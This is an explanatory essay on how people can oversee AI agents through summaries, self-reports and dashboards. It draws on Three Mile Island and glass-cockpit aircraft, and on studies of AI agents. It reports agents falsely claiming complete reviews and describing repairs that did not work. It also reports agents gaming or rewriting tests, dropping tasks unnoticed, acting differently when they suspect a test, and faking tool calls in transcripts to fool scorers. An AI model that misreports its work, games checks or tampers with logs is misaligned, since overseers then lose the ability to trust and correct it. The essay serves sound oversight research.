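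The slides were only one cause. Managers also refused when the engineers asked for pictures of the wing. Spaceflight Now reports that the investigators counted three such requests and at least eight other missed opportunities to discover the damage. Recordings of the Mission Management Team's meetings also show its leader hurrying to conclude that the flight was safe. A clearer slide would have been harder to ignore, though it might not have changed her mind.

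### Getting more out of a summary

One remedy is to have summaries cite their sources, as Anthropic's usage reports do. Ou and Lapata tried several ways of reintroducing the original text when merging summaries. The model could replace its intermediate summaries with relevant passages, revise them using the passages as evidence, or add citations. With Llama 3.1 models, these methods consistently beat ordinary merging on legal documents and stories.

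Citations work well for catching invented or exaggerated facts, because a reader can open the source and compare. They help much less with omissions, since a summary has no citation for what it leaves out. An interface that links each statement to its evidence makes checking faster but has the same limit.

Summarizing with a fixed question in mind deals with omissions more directly. Wu and colleagues checked whether final summaries of books and film scripts answered 100 questions about them. Ordinary summaries answered 10. When the team repeated the whole process for each question, including the question at every step, the summaries answered 29. The model could then keep details because they were relevant to the question, even if they didn't seem important in general. Twenty-nine is still low, but the model was an early one, and many of the questions seemed to be paired with the wrong book.

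The owner could ask how the system handles discount codes, but only if she thinks of discounts. She could rely less on foresight by asking broader questions, such as which rules determine an amount of money, or what the new system does differently from the old one. She should also require the summariser to write "none found" when there is nothing to report, so that she can tell an empty result from a skipped question. For Columbia, a standing question about how far the case lay outside the test data would have put the 640 on the first line of the slide instead of the last.

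Reviewers can also ask whether the agents have changed what they are trying to do. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a report the company published in August, describes researchers who followed a group of Claude agents mainly through scores, datasets and summaries. One agent decided to drop part of the task and recorded this in a shared notebook. Others followed, and it took three days for anyone to notice. "Did any agent drop or change part of the task?" would be a sensible question for every such summary.

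The owner can also use a second summariser told to look only for problems. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested how well eight AI models do this in software work. In one test, the researchers made 500 program changes that contradicted the documentation but still passed the existing tests, much like the owner's discount mistake. The best scores on the three measures were 0.61, 0.73 and 0.71 out of 1.

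Another test used 100 real sessions in which a programmer eventually objected to something a coding agent had done. Eight models saw the log up to that point and had to identify the decision that the programmer should check. With the original log, their scores ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 out of 1. Seven of the eight improved when given the same evidence grouped by activity, with links to its place in the log, but the best score was still only 0.52.

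These scores show that a clean result from a second model is fairly weak evidence that nothing is wrong, even when that model has the log and clear instructions. They don't mean that the models missed half of all serious problems, because only one objection counted in each session, and a model might have pointed out a different decision that also deserved attention.

A second summariser is less useful if it misses the same kinds of error as the first, which may happen when both are copies of one model. It should read the full record, not just the first summary.

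For the refund system, the owner could give a second model the files and the log and ask for a table of every rule that sets an amount, with the old rule, the new rule and a worked example using a discounted order. One row would show that the old system refunded £48 for the £60 pan and the new one refunds £60. She could see this was wrong without knowing the catalogue.

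## Reports that AI agents write about their own work

When the agent that built the shop's refund system writes a work report, it describes its own work, unlike a second model that summarises the system. This means the agent under review decides what the owner reads. Its training may also have rewarded reports of success whether or not they were true.

An agent can gain from a false report if graders see nothing else. Lang and colleagues analysed a similar case, in which an installation agent learned to hide its error messages. Suppose graders give ten points to a report of a finished job and six to one that admits a gap. An agent that has skipped part of the job then earns four more points by hiding the gap. If the graders checked the log in a fraction q of cases and gave nothing for a false claim, hiding the gap would earn 10(1 − q) points on average. Admitting it would then earn more only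 if they checked more than 40% of the time.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, suggest that something like this leads agents to claim work they haven't done. Another explanation they offer is that the training tasks are so easy that a model always does the work it reports. Training then never separates doing the work from claiming to have done it, and the difference appears only when a task is long or tedious. They tested neither explanation, although they note that OpenAI blamed false claims by its o3 model on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. Neither explanation requires an intention to deceive. Researchers can also avoid the question of intent by comparing an agent's report with its log.

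### Reviews that skip files

Smyth's team made this comparison with OverclaimBench, a set of five file-review tasks: turning a software team's list of pending work into a planning brief, vetting a collection of mathematical proofs, auditing the security of a billing service, reviewing infrastructure settings, and deciding whether a payment service is ready for release. Each model could take in all of a task's files at once, so no agent had to skip any for lack of room. In the prompts, the team asked the agents to report how they had scoped their review and did not pressure them to claim success.

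The researchers also planted one to four defects in each task and recorded which lines someone would have to read to find each one. They ran twelve models 20 times per task. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks, which left 1,140 runs.

A file counted as read if the agent, or any helper agent it started, saw even one line that appeared in no other file. An AI judge then compared the list of unread files with what the agent had written about its review.

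| What the agent did | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Read something from every file | 366 (32.1%) | 32.4% |
| Skipped files and admitted a gap | 152 (13.3%) | 76.8% |
| Skipped files and didn't mention it | 213 (18.7%) | 42.0% |
| Skipped files and claimed a complete review | 409 (35.9%) | 58.2% |

Agents skipped at least one file in 67.9% of runs, and in 80.4% of those runs they misled the reader, either by making a false claim or by not mentioning the gap. They admitted a gap in 152 runs. In 63% of the other 988, they had also skipped something, so on tasks like these an agent has probably skipped something even when its report mentions no gap.

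Models misled readers in different ways. When Claude Opus 5 skipped files, it disclosed this 41% of the time and falsely claimed a complete review the other 59%. Grok-4.6 rarely made a false claim, but it did not mention the skipped files in 54 of its 82 incomplete reviews.

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had read something from every file. Some of this difference may come from the tasks, since agents completed some reviews more often than others and some defects were harder to find. That would also help explain why agents that admitted a gap did worst, since many of those runs came from the proof task, whose defects were the hardest to detect. But reading clearly mattered, because agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had seen all the necessary lines and 1.8% when they hadn't.

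Using more helper agents didn't make the reports more honest. In another 1,200 runs with six models, the researchers either required or prohibited helpers. Requiring them made reviews more complete, but when a review was still incomplete, each model failed to disclose this at least 83% of the time. The main agent may not know what its helpers skipped. Anthropic acknowledges in documentation quoted by Smyth and colleagues that Opus 5 can pass on helpers' claims without verifying them.

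These rates don't apply to all agent work. The team designed the tasks to need thorough reading because simpler ones didn't reliably produce false claims, and they developed them mainly by testing Claude Opus. But a long, tedious review is the sort of job people would like to hand over. A file could also count as read based on a single line, and only 19.3% of runs covered every line that was unique to one file.

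### A repair that repaired nothing

Agents also misreport work they really did. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, describe a user whose program kept failing because its database was missing tables. The agent added calls to a routine that was supposed to create the tables when the program started. It then reported that this "ensures tables exist" before other parts of the program look for them.

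The user restarted the server and got the same errors. When challenged, the agent looked at the routine again and found the fault. The routine received its database instructions in chunks and threw away any chunk that began with a comment. Every chunk did, so the routine created no tables.

A reader who opened the changed file would have found the new calls the agent described. But a call to a routine doesn't show that the routine works. To support its claim, the agent needed to start the program and list the tables. The user in effect ran that acceptance test by restarting the server, and could see the result without knowing anything about databases.

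Yang's team found this example in SWE-chat, a collection of real coding sessions that developers agreed to make public. They looked for cases in which a user challenged a claim in an agent's report and the agent then admitted that the claim was wrong or unsupported. Of the 339 such claims they could classify, 69.3% overstated success, as in the database repair. In another case, an agent merged changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had sent the work to the wrong copy of the project.

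A further 13.3% of the claims misreported an action, a number or the result of a check. In 12.4%, the agent gave a wrong or unproven technical explanation, and in 8.3% it attached real evidence to the wrong thing. One agent reported that a new fix was "deployed and healthy" when the healthy result came from an older version. A few claims fell into more than one of these categories.

Overstated success may make up a smaller share of the errors that nobody noticed than of those that people did. Users tend to find out when a program still fails, but they have less reason to question an explanation of why it failed.

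To estimate how common false claims are, the researchers therefore drew a separate random sample of sessions and took one report from each. One researcher compared every checkable claim with the log, and another verified the labels. Of 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one claim that the log contradicted or didn't support, and 57 of these contained three or more. A claim counted as unsupported only if specific evidence was missing, not merely because the agent hadn't run a test. The researchers couldn't judge some claims because they lacked the records, and the true share could be higher if any of those were false.

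### Why estimates range from 1.7% to 37%

Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) found a much lower figure in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*. They examined 23,247 code changes that five AI agents had proposed on GitHub. The agent's description clearly mismatched the code in 406 of them, or 1.7%.

They compared descriptions with code by a score made up of three parts, each between 0 and 1. Part *a* measures whether the length of the description suits the amount of code changed. Part *b* measures whether the kinds of file it mentions, such as tests, really changed, and part *c* whether its wording suits the type of task. The score is

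s = 0.3a + 0.4b + 0.3c,

and anything below 0.61 counts as a clear mismatch. Suppose an agent writes that it added tests but changed no test files, and the description gets 0 for *b*. Even with full marks on the other two parts it scores 0.6, just under the threshold.

The database repair would probably have passed, because the agent had changed the program's database setup code, as it claimed. The score doesn't measure whether a change worked, and most of the false claims in Yang's collection were about whether changes worked.

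Gong's team also set a strict threshold for counting a mismatch. When people checked a sample by hand, descriptions that partly matched the code counted as matching. Yang's team counted a whole report as unfaithful if a single claim in it failed, which makes long reports more likely to fail. If each claim had a 5% chance of being false, independently of the others, a report with ten claims would have about a 40% chance of containing at least one false claim.

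The score also misses many mismatches. On 600 descriptions that people had labelled, it found 54.8% of the clear mismatches (its recall), and 74.2% of the descriptions it flagged were real mismatches (its precision). If those rates held for the full set, about 301 of the 406 flagged descriptions would be real mismatches, and the full set would contain about 550. That would raise the estimate from 1.7% to only 2.4%. The labelled sample deliberately covered the whole range of scores, so it may not represent the full set well. Still, differences in what the two studies counted probably explain far more of the gap between their results than the missed cases do. The studies also covered different kinds of text and different agents.

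Gong and colleagues then classified 432 full or partial mismatches by hand. In 45.4%, the agent described changes it hadn't made. In 22.0%, it didn't mention significant changes, and 18.8% were placeholders or boilerplate. Some mismatches are easy to spot, and the researchers advise reviewers to start by checking that the proposed change isn't empty. Projects accepted 28.3% of the clearly mismatched changes and 80.0% of the others. The lower rate may be because reviewers noticed the mismatches or because the agents left the work unfinished.

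Two other studies measured misreporting as a share of complaints about agents, not as a share of all agent reports. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, collected 16,118 problems that developers had objected to in 20,574 coding sessions, and 22.58% involved an agent misreporting its own work. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, found 6,623 descriptions of agent failures on Reddit. Of these, 17.3% involved misrepresentation of some kind, and 10.3% were about agents reporting actions they hadn't taken. If agents got better at following instructions, complaints about instructions would fall and the share about misreporting would rise, even if reports were as honest as before.

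This may be part of what Tang and colleagues observed. Developers' objections to agents' work became less frequent between February 2025 and April 2026, but a growing share of them concerned misreporting. The rise in that share was statistically significant overall, but not within either of the two kinds of coding tool the researchers studied. They suggest that honest reporting is harder to measure than working code, and so harder to reward in training.

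### What a reader could notice

Tang's count includes only problems that a developer noticed and mentioned. The shop owner's chance of noticing a bad report depends on whether the agent made a false claim, failed to mention a gap, or expressed more confidence than its evidence supported.

A reviewer can often catch a false claim about something she can see or count. In one of Yang's cases, an agent reported that a list of pending tasks had grown from 6 to 14. When the user asked how, the agent counted again and found ten. Another agent described a list with "infinite scroll", but anyone who opened the page could see that it had a button for loading more items. False claims about the inside of the code are harder to catch. A Reddit user in Mittal's collection described an agent that reported updating 15 files. The user discovered only later that it hadn't updated one of them, and that it had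 defined a function there that nothing called.

When a report doesn't mention a gap, the owner has no statement to check, so she needs a list of everything the report should cover. This list is easy to get when the agent skipped a file, because she can ask for the names of all fourteen files and what the agent read in each. A list of every kind of order is much harder to get.

Unsupported confidence is probably the hardest for her to recognise, because the evidence behind it is often real. One agent in Yang's collection tested a plugin with a stand-in for the software it would run in. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent told the user that the plugin should start normally, but the plugin hung on the next attempt. Another agent ran a code checker, kept only the line showing that it had checked 236 files, and reported "All clean". That line showed only that the check had run. A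 programmer who knew the tool might have asked for the rest of the output, but a non-expert would see a real check and a reassuring result.

Experienced users also suspect that more severe agent failures are harder to notice. Mittal and colleagues found this when they asked 73 users to rate written examples of 23 kinds of failure. Only 14 to 17 people rated each kind, and the study didn't test whether they could spot real failures. People who had never experienced a particular kind of failure thought it harder to notice than people who had, so some of the difficulty may disappear with practice.

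Once someone notices a false claim, correcting it is usually quick. In the cases Yang's team followed, dealing with one took a median of three further messages from the user and under six minutes of recorded agent time. But agents seldom start the correction. Among the 1,504 problems in Tang's data whose resolution appears in the conversation, agents corrected about 3% without prompting, and in more than 91% the developer had to object first. An owner who can't tell that anything is wrong won't object, so she benefits little from an agent's ability to fix mistakes quickly.

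### Have newer models become more honest?

AI developers now measure false reporting themselves, and some of their results show a large improvement. Digital Applied (2026) describes a test from Anthropic's June documentation in which models had to summarise a coding session with failing tests and missing features. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Fable 5 and 3.7% for Opus 4.8.

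Fable 5 did far worse on OverclaimBench. It skipped files in 53 of its 100 runs, and in 40 of those it either said the review was complete or didn't mention the gap. The tests probably measure different abilities. In Anthropic's test, the failures appear in the session that the model summarises. A skipped file leaves no error message, so an agent must compare what it did with what the task required to report it honestly. Training a model to admit visible failures may not teach it to make this comparison. OpenAI, for example, reduced o3's false claims by giving it impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. OpenAI's later GPT-5.6 models still misled the reader in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews on OverclaimBench.

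Anthropic has since replaced the Claude models that OverclaimBench tested. According to Anthropic, the newer Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models and more often complied when a system prompt (the standing instructions from whoever deploys the model) told it to lie. This matters if the owner buys her agent from a company that writes the system prompt.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, released in September, describes gains over Opus 5 in long professional tasks. A more capable agent may skip less and so have fewer gaps to hide. However, Smyth and colleagues found that within the Claude and GPT families, more capable models were about as likely as weaker ones to mislead the reader when a review was incomplete. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that testers found its November models communicate more clearly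 than their predecessors. Clearer reports are easier to follow, but they can still be false.

Models may also behave differently in developers' own tests because they suspect they are being tested. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites an audit in which Anthropic's researchers examined signals inside Mythos 5.2 while it worked. The model treated the situation as a test, and this affected a choice it made, in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 32% for Opus 5. The audit covered many kinds of behaviour, so it doesn't show that the model reports its work more honestly when it suspects a test. But cheema argues that Anthropic gives little idea of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that information, a low rate of false claims in testing may not carry over to ordinary use.

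### Checking claims against the log

The owner can instead have another system check the report against the agent's log. Yang and colleagues built one, called FaithDetector, with OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. It picks out the statements in the report that it can check and compares each with the log, looking for the patterns the researchers had found in the admitted cases, such as a test result from another version. It then marks each statement as faithful or unfaithful and gives its evidence.

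They tested FaithDetector on 2,356 claims from 409 of the reports they had labelled. Its headline result is a macro-F1 score of 93.06%, which is the average of its F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful claims. An F1 score combines precision and recall. The result for unfaithful claims is more useful, because faithful claims were much more numerous and easier to classify. The published rates imply that 484 claims were unfaithful. FaithDetector caught 421 of them, missed 63 and wrongly flagged 42 faithful claims.

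The researchers also gave GPT-6 Astra the same reports and logs and simply asked it to find any unfaithful claims. It caught about 289 of the 484 and raised 78 false alarms. An owner who asks a strong model to check a report against its log in this way should expect it to miss about two in five false claims.

FaithDetector does much better. About one claim in five was unfaithful before the check, compared with one in thirty among the claims it passed. This result may be somewhat optimistic, because the test left out claims that the researchers couldn't settle from the log, and FaithDetector may share some of the researchers' mistakes. All the sessions also came from public projects. FaithDetector was sometimes too strict. For example, it rejected a claim that an installation command had created a certain file because the agent hadn't looked for the file afterwards, even though the command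 normally creates it.

An alarm is less useful to a non-expert than to a programmer. Yang and colleagues expect the reviewer to verify the evidence that comes with each alarm, and the owner often couldn't do that. She could still ask the agent to demonstrate its claim, for example by refunding a real order.

The method also cannot check what an agent leaves out of its report. To find skipped files, the owner needs a count like the one in OverclaimBench. A simple program can make this count without AI judgement by using the log to list every file the agent read from, although a file is listed even if the agent read only one line of it.

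An accurate report can describe faulty work. If the shop's agent truthfully writes that refund amounts now come from the product catalogue, FaithDetector should pass the claim, even if the change was a mistake. Checking a report against the log can show whether the agent did what it described, but someone still has to decide whether it was the right thing to do.

Another approach is to catch the problem before the agent finishes its report. In *MCAIR*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier that uses a model's internal signals to estimate, at each step, the risk that it will falsely report success. When the risk gets too high, the system prompts the agent to recheck its evidence and disclose any failure or substitute source. This reduced false reports of success by 40.6% on average. The experiments used three small open models, mostly on tasks that the researchers had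 made impossible to complete as instructed. The method also needs access to the model's internal signals, which customers of companies like OpenAI and Anthropic don't have.

Developers could use a system like FaithDetector in training, so that an agent loses points for false claims. Yang and colleagues warn that this might teach agents to write false claims that the detector can't catch. They suggest scoring the report separately from the task and including some overcautious reports in the test. Otherwise an agent could get a perfect score for honesty by claiming nothing, and the owner would learn less about the work it actually did.

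All these checks, except the one based on internal signals, depend on the log being genuine. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI systems, into OpenAI agents that broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents were trying to cheat on a test and expected the scorer to inspect their transcripts, so they experimented with ways to tamper with the transcripts. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of faked tool calls. A log is therefore much better evidence if the software that runs the tools writes it and stores it where the agent has no permission to change it.

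## Dashboards and status indicators

The owner could also watch measurements instead of reading what her agent writes. A dashboard takes seconds to read, and if separate software collects the numbers, the agent doesn't choose what the dashboard shows. Power stations and aircraft have depended on such displays for decades, but some of their indicators misled the people watching them even while working exactly as designed.

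Every indicator is the end of a chain that starts with the real state it is meant to track. For the shop's complaints gauge, the real state is whether customers get the right refunds. The sensor is the complaint form on the website. A calculation turns the forms into a weekly number of complaints per 1,000 refunds, and the display shows a green light when that number is below five. The owner then takes the green light to mean that refunds are correct.

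Any link can fail. The sensor can break, or it can measure something other than what the owner cares about. For example, overpaid customers seldom fill in the form, so the sensor misses most of them. The calculation can use a wrong formula or hide one terrible day in a good week's average. The display can be late, or too crowded for her to notice the light that matters. She can also read more into the light than the sensor measured. Faster updates and a clearer screen won't correct a misleading green light if the sensor measures the wrong thing.

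### The relief valve at Three Mile Island

At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, pumps stopped at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system. A relief valve opened to let off steam and water, as designed. When the pressure had dropped, the control system cut the power that held the valve open, and a light on the control panel showed that the power was off. The operators concluded that the valve had closed, but it had stuck open.

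After a valve at Three Mile Island stuck open a year before the accident, the plant installed an indicator light for it. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve, according to the Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island*. It could reveal a failure to send the signal, but it looked the same whether the valve then closed or stuck open. At reactors from the same manufacturer, such valves had opened about 150 times and stuck open three times, so an operator who always assumed that the valve had closed would have been right about 98% of the time, with or without the light.

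Other instruments showed signs of the leak. The pipe below the valve reached 285°F, and an emergency procedure listed 200°F as a sign that the valve was open. But the pipe was often close to 200°F because of small leaks, so the operators attributed the high reading to leftover heat. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the operators could not suppress the unimportant ones. Some key indicators were on the back of the control panel, and the printer that recorded alarms fell more than an hour behind.

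The operators also misread an accurate gauge. It showed the water level in a tank connected to the reactor, and they took a high level to mean that the whole cooling system was nearly full. But steam was forming in the reactor and pushing water into the tank, so the level rose while the system was losing water. The operators cut the emergency water supply from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The Commission concluded that if the operators had left it running, the reactor core would have escaped damage even with the valve open. The leak continued for 2 hours and 22 minutes, until the operators shut a backup valve.

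The light was therefore one cause among several, and better training might have made up for it. Eighteen months earlier, a similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant, which was running at only 9% of full power. Operators shut the backup valve after about 20 minutes, and there were no serious consequences. The manufacturer and the regulator both investigated, but neither told other plants how their operators should respond.

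### What plants changed afterwards

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) then required plants to show the position of these valves in the control room, as the NRC's *Reactor Coolant System Relief and Safety Valves Testing Requirements* records. EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, evaluated sensors that attach to the outside of a valve or a nearby pipe and pick up the noise of steam rushing through. These sensors respond to the leak itself, so operators can tell a valve that is stuck open from one that is closed.

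In 1980 the NRC also approved a new kind of dashboard for every nuclear plant, the **safety parameter display system**. The requirements (NRC, 1984) called for a concise, continuous display near the operators that let them judge a few critical functions, such as whether the reaction was under control, heat was leaving the core and the cooling system was intact. The old panels mostly showed the state of individual devices. At Three Mile Island, falling pressure together with a steady coolant temperature should have revealed the leak, but the operators had to connect the two readings themselves while alarms sounded.

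These displays proved hard to build. By 1988 the NRC had audited about 50, and roughly 70% of the systems that plants had declared operational failed at least one basic requirement, according to *Safety parameter display systems*. The audits found no serious safety concerns, but anyone who relied on the word "operational" would have been too optimistic about most of these systems.

### Better screens in light aircraft

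A good display doesn't guarantee good decisions either. In the early 2000s, makers of light aircraft replaced round dials with computer screens that combine flight, navigation and weather information. Pilots call this a glass cockpit. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) expected glass cockpits to make flying safer. In 2010 it published a study of 8,364 single-engine aircraft built between 2002 and 2006. The figures below come from AeroSafety World's *No Measurable Improvement* (2010) and *NTSB Glass Cockpit Safety Study Concludes Pilots Need More Training*.

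| | Conventional dials | Glass cockpit |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 2,848 | 5,516 |
| Accidents, 2002–2008 | 141 | 125 |
| Fatal accidents, 2002–2008 | 23 | 39 |
| Accidents per 100,000 flight hours, 2006–2007 | 3.71 | 3.77 |
| Fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours, 2006–2007 | 0.43 | 1.03 |

A safety dashboard could make either group of aircraft look safer, depending on which rate it showed. The group with glass cockpits had fewer than half as many accidents per aircraft as the other group. Per hour flown, the two groups had almost the same accident rate, but the fatal accident rate was more than twice as high in the group with glass cockpits. The fatal accident rates are uncertain because they are based on small numbers.

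The two groups also flew differently. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2010) explains that flight schools used the conventional aircraft more, so those aircraft had more low-speed accidents during take-off and landing. Pilots took the glass-cockpit aircraft on longer trips and flew on instruments more, where accidents are more often fatal. Those pilots were more experienced on average, so general inexperience doesn't explain the deaths, although some may have been new to the screens. The NTSB concluded that the study showed no significant improvement in safety.

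Kenny, in *The Accident Record of Technologically Advanced Aircraft*, criticised the NTSB for overlooking another difference, which was that several powerful new designs came onto the market at about the same time as the screens, and nearly all had glass cockpits. Kenny followed more than 20,000 aircraft and compared similar models. The new designs had a fatal accident rate more than 60% higher than the most comparable older ones, but within each class the type of display made little difference. Among the older designs, aircraft with glass cockpits even had lower fatal accident rates.

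Kenny's comparison makes it unlikely that the screens themselves doubled the risk of a fatal accident, but it also shows little sign of the large safety gain many people expected. One possible reason is that pilots with better displays attempt harder flights. People who supervise AI agents could similarly use a better dashboard to hand over more work instead of checking the same work more carefully.

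Combining instruments also created a new kind of failure. In 2007, over New Mexico, something blocked the tube that an aircraft used to sense its airspeed. The glass cockpit lost airspeed, altitude and rate of climb together because one computer supplied all three, whereas a conventional panel would have lost only airspeed. The screen showed that the computer had failed, but not why or whether the pilot could fix it in flight. Several gauges on one dashboard can likewise fail together when they depend on the same source.

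### Green lights on AI work

AI agents produce status signals of their own, and people easily read too much into them.

| Indicator | What it measures | What the reader takes it to mean |
|---|---|---|
| "Task complete" | The agent stopped and marked the task as finished | The job is done |
| "All tests passed" | Every test that ran gave the expected result | The software works |
| "Coverage: 95%" | The tests ran 95% of the lines of code | The tests checked 95% of what the software does |
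| "12 agents active" | Twelve agents are running and have reported no failure | Twelve agents are making progress on the right tasks |

"Task complete" is the most like the light at Three Mile Island, since it can show that the agent gave the last command without showing what the command did. The shop's refund page would have the same fault if it displayed "refund sent" as soon as the system contacted the payment provider, because the message would appear even if the provider refused the payment. A message based on the provider's confirmation would be better, and one based on the bank statement would be better still.

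Coverage percentages look rigorous but are easy to misread, because they measure only how much of the code ran during testing. Suppose every refund runs the same ten lines of code, which wrongly refund the list price on discounted orders. A single test with a full-price order runs all ten lines, so coverage is 100% even though the test misses the bug. A low percentage is useful because it shows that some of the code is untested, but a high one does not show that the tests covered enough cases or checked the results.

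Another problem is that boards tracking many agents usually show each agent's state instead of the state of its work. *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) proposes following each agent through three stages: initiation, active operation, and completion or termination. A person sets the agent's goals and limits at the start, and the system automatically keeps a journal of what the agent does. The journal would help someone investigate a mistake, but the stage alone reveals little about the work. The Claude agents that dropped part of their task without anyone noticing for three days could have appeared as active the whole time. The paper is a design proposal, so it doesn't settle whether people watching the board would notice an error.

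More agents also mean more alarms. Suppose the owner runs 20 agents that each finish ten tasks a day. One task in 100 contains a serious error, and the board flags half of those errors and 5% of the good tasks. On an average day she sees one real alarm and about ten false ones, while another serious error raises no alarm. After a few weeks she may dismiss alarms for the same reason the operators dismissed the hot pipe.

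### When the indicator becomes the target

Indicators are even less reliable when someone has a reason to improve them. **Goodhart's law**, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as the principle that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. A number can be informative before anyone aims for it, because good work normally produces it. Once people are rewarded for the number, they look for easier ways to get it.

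*Is This Code Mine?* describes a student software course in which the assignment set a target of 100,000 lines of code, and some students had their AI agents add filler to reach it. Padding a program by hand takes effort and is easy to recognise, but an agent can do it after a single prompt, and the result still runs and passes its own tests. Without the filler, the total for all projects fell from 781,000 lines to about 380,000, and only one project still reached the target. The teachers could detect the filler because they had the complete record, including messages in which the students' changes were openly labelled as filler.

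The line count in that course was accurate, because the extra lines really existed. Worse, an agent that can influence the measurement can change the indicator without changing the work. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) tests for this with a simulated customer-service job. The model has to send each customer a link for rating the conversation, and the test measures whether it leaves out the link more often when the customer is angry. Suppose 80 satisfied customers would give five stars and 20 angry ones would give one. The true average is 4.2, but if the angry customers never get the link, the dashboard shows 5.

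In software, the test result is the indicator most worth gaming. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often agents game it. They took tasks from existing benchmarks and altered the tests to contradict the written instructions, either by changing a single expected answer or by adding a test that conflicted with an existing one. They told the agents to follow the instructions and leave the tests alone, so an agent could pass only by breaking the rules.

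OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one changed answer and 54% of those with conflicting tests. SWE-bench problems involve programs with many files. On short, self-contained problems with one changed answer, GPT-5 passed only 2.9%. The rates therefore depend heavily on the kind of work, and they apply to tasks that no agent could complete honestly. Newer models have since replaced all those tested.

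A dashboard can be mostly accurate and still hide more than half of the failures. Suppose 50 of 1,000 tasks are impossible as written, and the agent does the other 950 correctly but games the impossible ones 54% of the time. The dashboard shows 977 green results, of which only 27, or 2.8%, are false. But those 27 are more than half of the 50 tasks the owner most needs to hear about.

Simple precautions made a large difference:

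- **Clearer instructions.** On short problems with conflicting tests, GPT-5's rate fell from 92% to 1% when the prompt told it to stop and explain any faulty test. The same prompt reduced o3's rate only to 33%.
- **A way to ask for help.** When agents could stop and flag a task for a person, GPT-5's rate on the larger tasks with conflicting tests fell from 54% to 9%. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less.
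- **Protected tests.** Hiding the tests cut gaming to nearly zero, but agents then did worse on ordinary tasks. Letting them read the tests without changing them preserved their performance, but some kinds of gaming remained.

Zhong and colleagues also had AI models check the agents' transcripts for gaming. These monitors caught 86% to 89% of cases on the short problems but only 42% to 65% on the larger ones.

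Work from 2026 suggests that agents are most likely to game checks when they are struggling. In *SysAdmin* (2026), some models that couldn't complete a task satisfied its tests or coverage checks without doing the work. *DeltaML-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on machine-learning research, reports 45 runs flagged for gaming. In 89% of them, the agent had repeated technical failures, such as running out of memory, and gaming clustered after it had used 60% of its time or budget. The paper doesn't establish that the failures caused the gaming. But a dashboard that shows only the latest result hides earlier failures, and a check that passes after eight failed attempts probably deserves a closer look than one that passes the first time.

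Agents can also make an indicator misleading without touching the tests. *SpecBench* (2026) studies larger programs, of 1,500 to 110,000 lines. The problem there comes from poor architecture, with agents building each feature in isolation. Tests of single features could then all pass even though the features don't work properly together.

A failing status can also be wrong, because some tests demand details the task never mentions. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) used two AI judges to find such tests in benchmarks. The judges flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of those in a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro. On tasks that people had audited, they caught 89% of the faulty ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the good ones. When the researchers relaxed the tests on flagged tasks, 61% of 2,186 failed patches passed. Maintainers in the earlier experiment rarely found such unfair rejections,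 but they looked at far fewer failures and could also reject a patch for faults that a relaxed test misses.

An agent that faces an unfair test is in much the same position as the agents in ImpossibleBench, because it may get a red light for an honest, correct solution. Repairing bad tests therefore removes a source of false alarms and a reason for agents to game the tests.

### What an average hides

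An indicator can measure the right thing, with nobody gaming it, and still hide the most serious error. Suppose the owner compares two agents over 1,000 tasks each. Agent A makes a £2 mistake in 50 of them, so its success rate is 95% and the total damage is £100. Agent B does 999 tasks perfectly, a success rate of 99.9%, but in the remaining one it deletes the customer database, which costs £200,000 to rebuild. A dashboard that ranks agents by success rate puts B first, although B did 2,000 times as much damage.

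Averaging amounts of money can be just as misleading. If the shop pays 5,000 refunds a month with an average of £40, and one refund of £48 goes out as £4,800, the average rises by only 95p. The owner would probably take that for ordinary variation, but would spot the mistake immediately if the dashboard showed the largest refund of the month. A dashboard should therefore display extremes as well as averages. It should also count actions that are hard to undo, such as deletions and large payments, separately.

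A dashboard can't show errors that haven't happened yet, however well it is designed. If an agent makes a disastrous mistake once in 1,000 tasks on average, there is an 82% chance that it will make none in its first 200. The owner would then see a success rate of 100%. To detect or reduce the risk, she would need to run more tasks, deliberately test dangerous cases, or limit what the agent can do.

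For the refund system, she could replace the complaints gauge with a count of orders on which the shop has refunded more than it received. This count would miss the customer who returned only the £60 pan, because £60 is less than the £80 paid for the order. But it would rise the first time a customer returned a whole discounted order, even if that customer never complained. It would be more useful if she could click on it to see the orders it counts.

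Before relying on the new gauge, she should check that it can turn red. In a test copy of the shop, she could pay £80 for an order, refund £100 and see whether the count goes up. At Three Mile Island, holding the valve open while the control system sent the signal to close it would have shown that the light couldn't detect a stuck valve.

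## Layered views that lead from overview to detail

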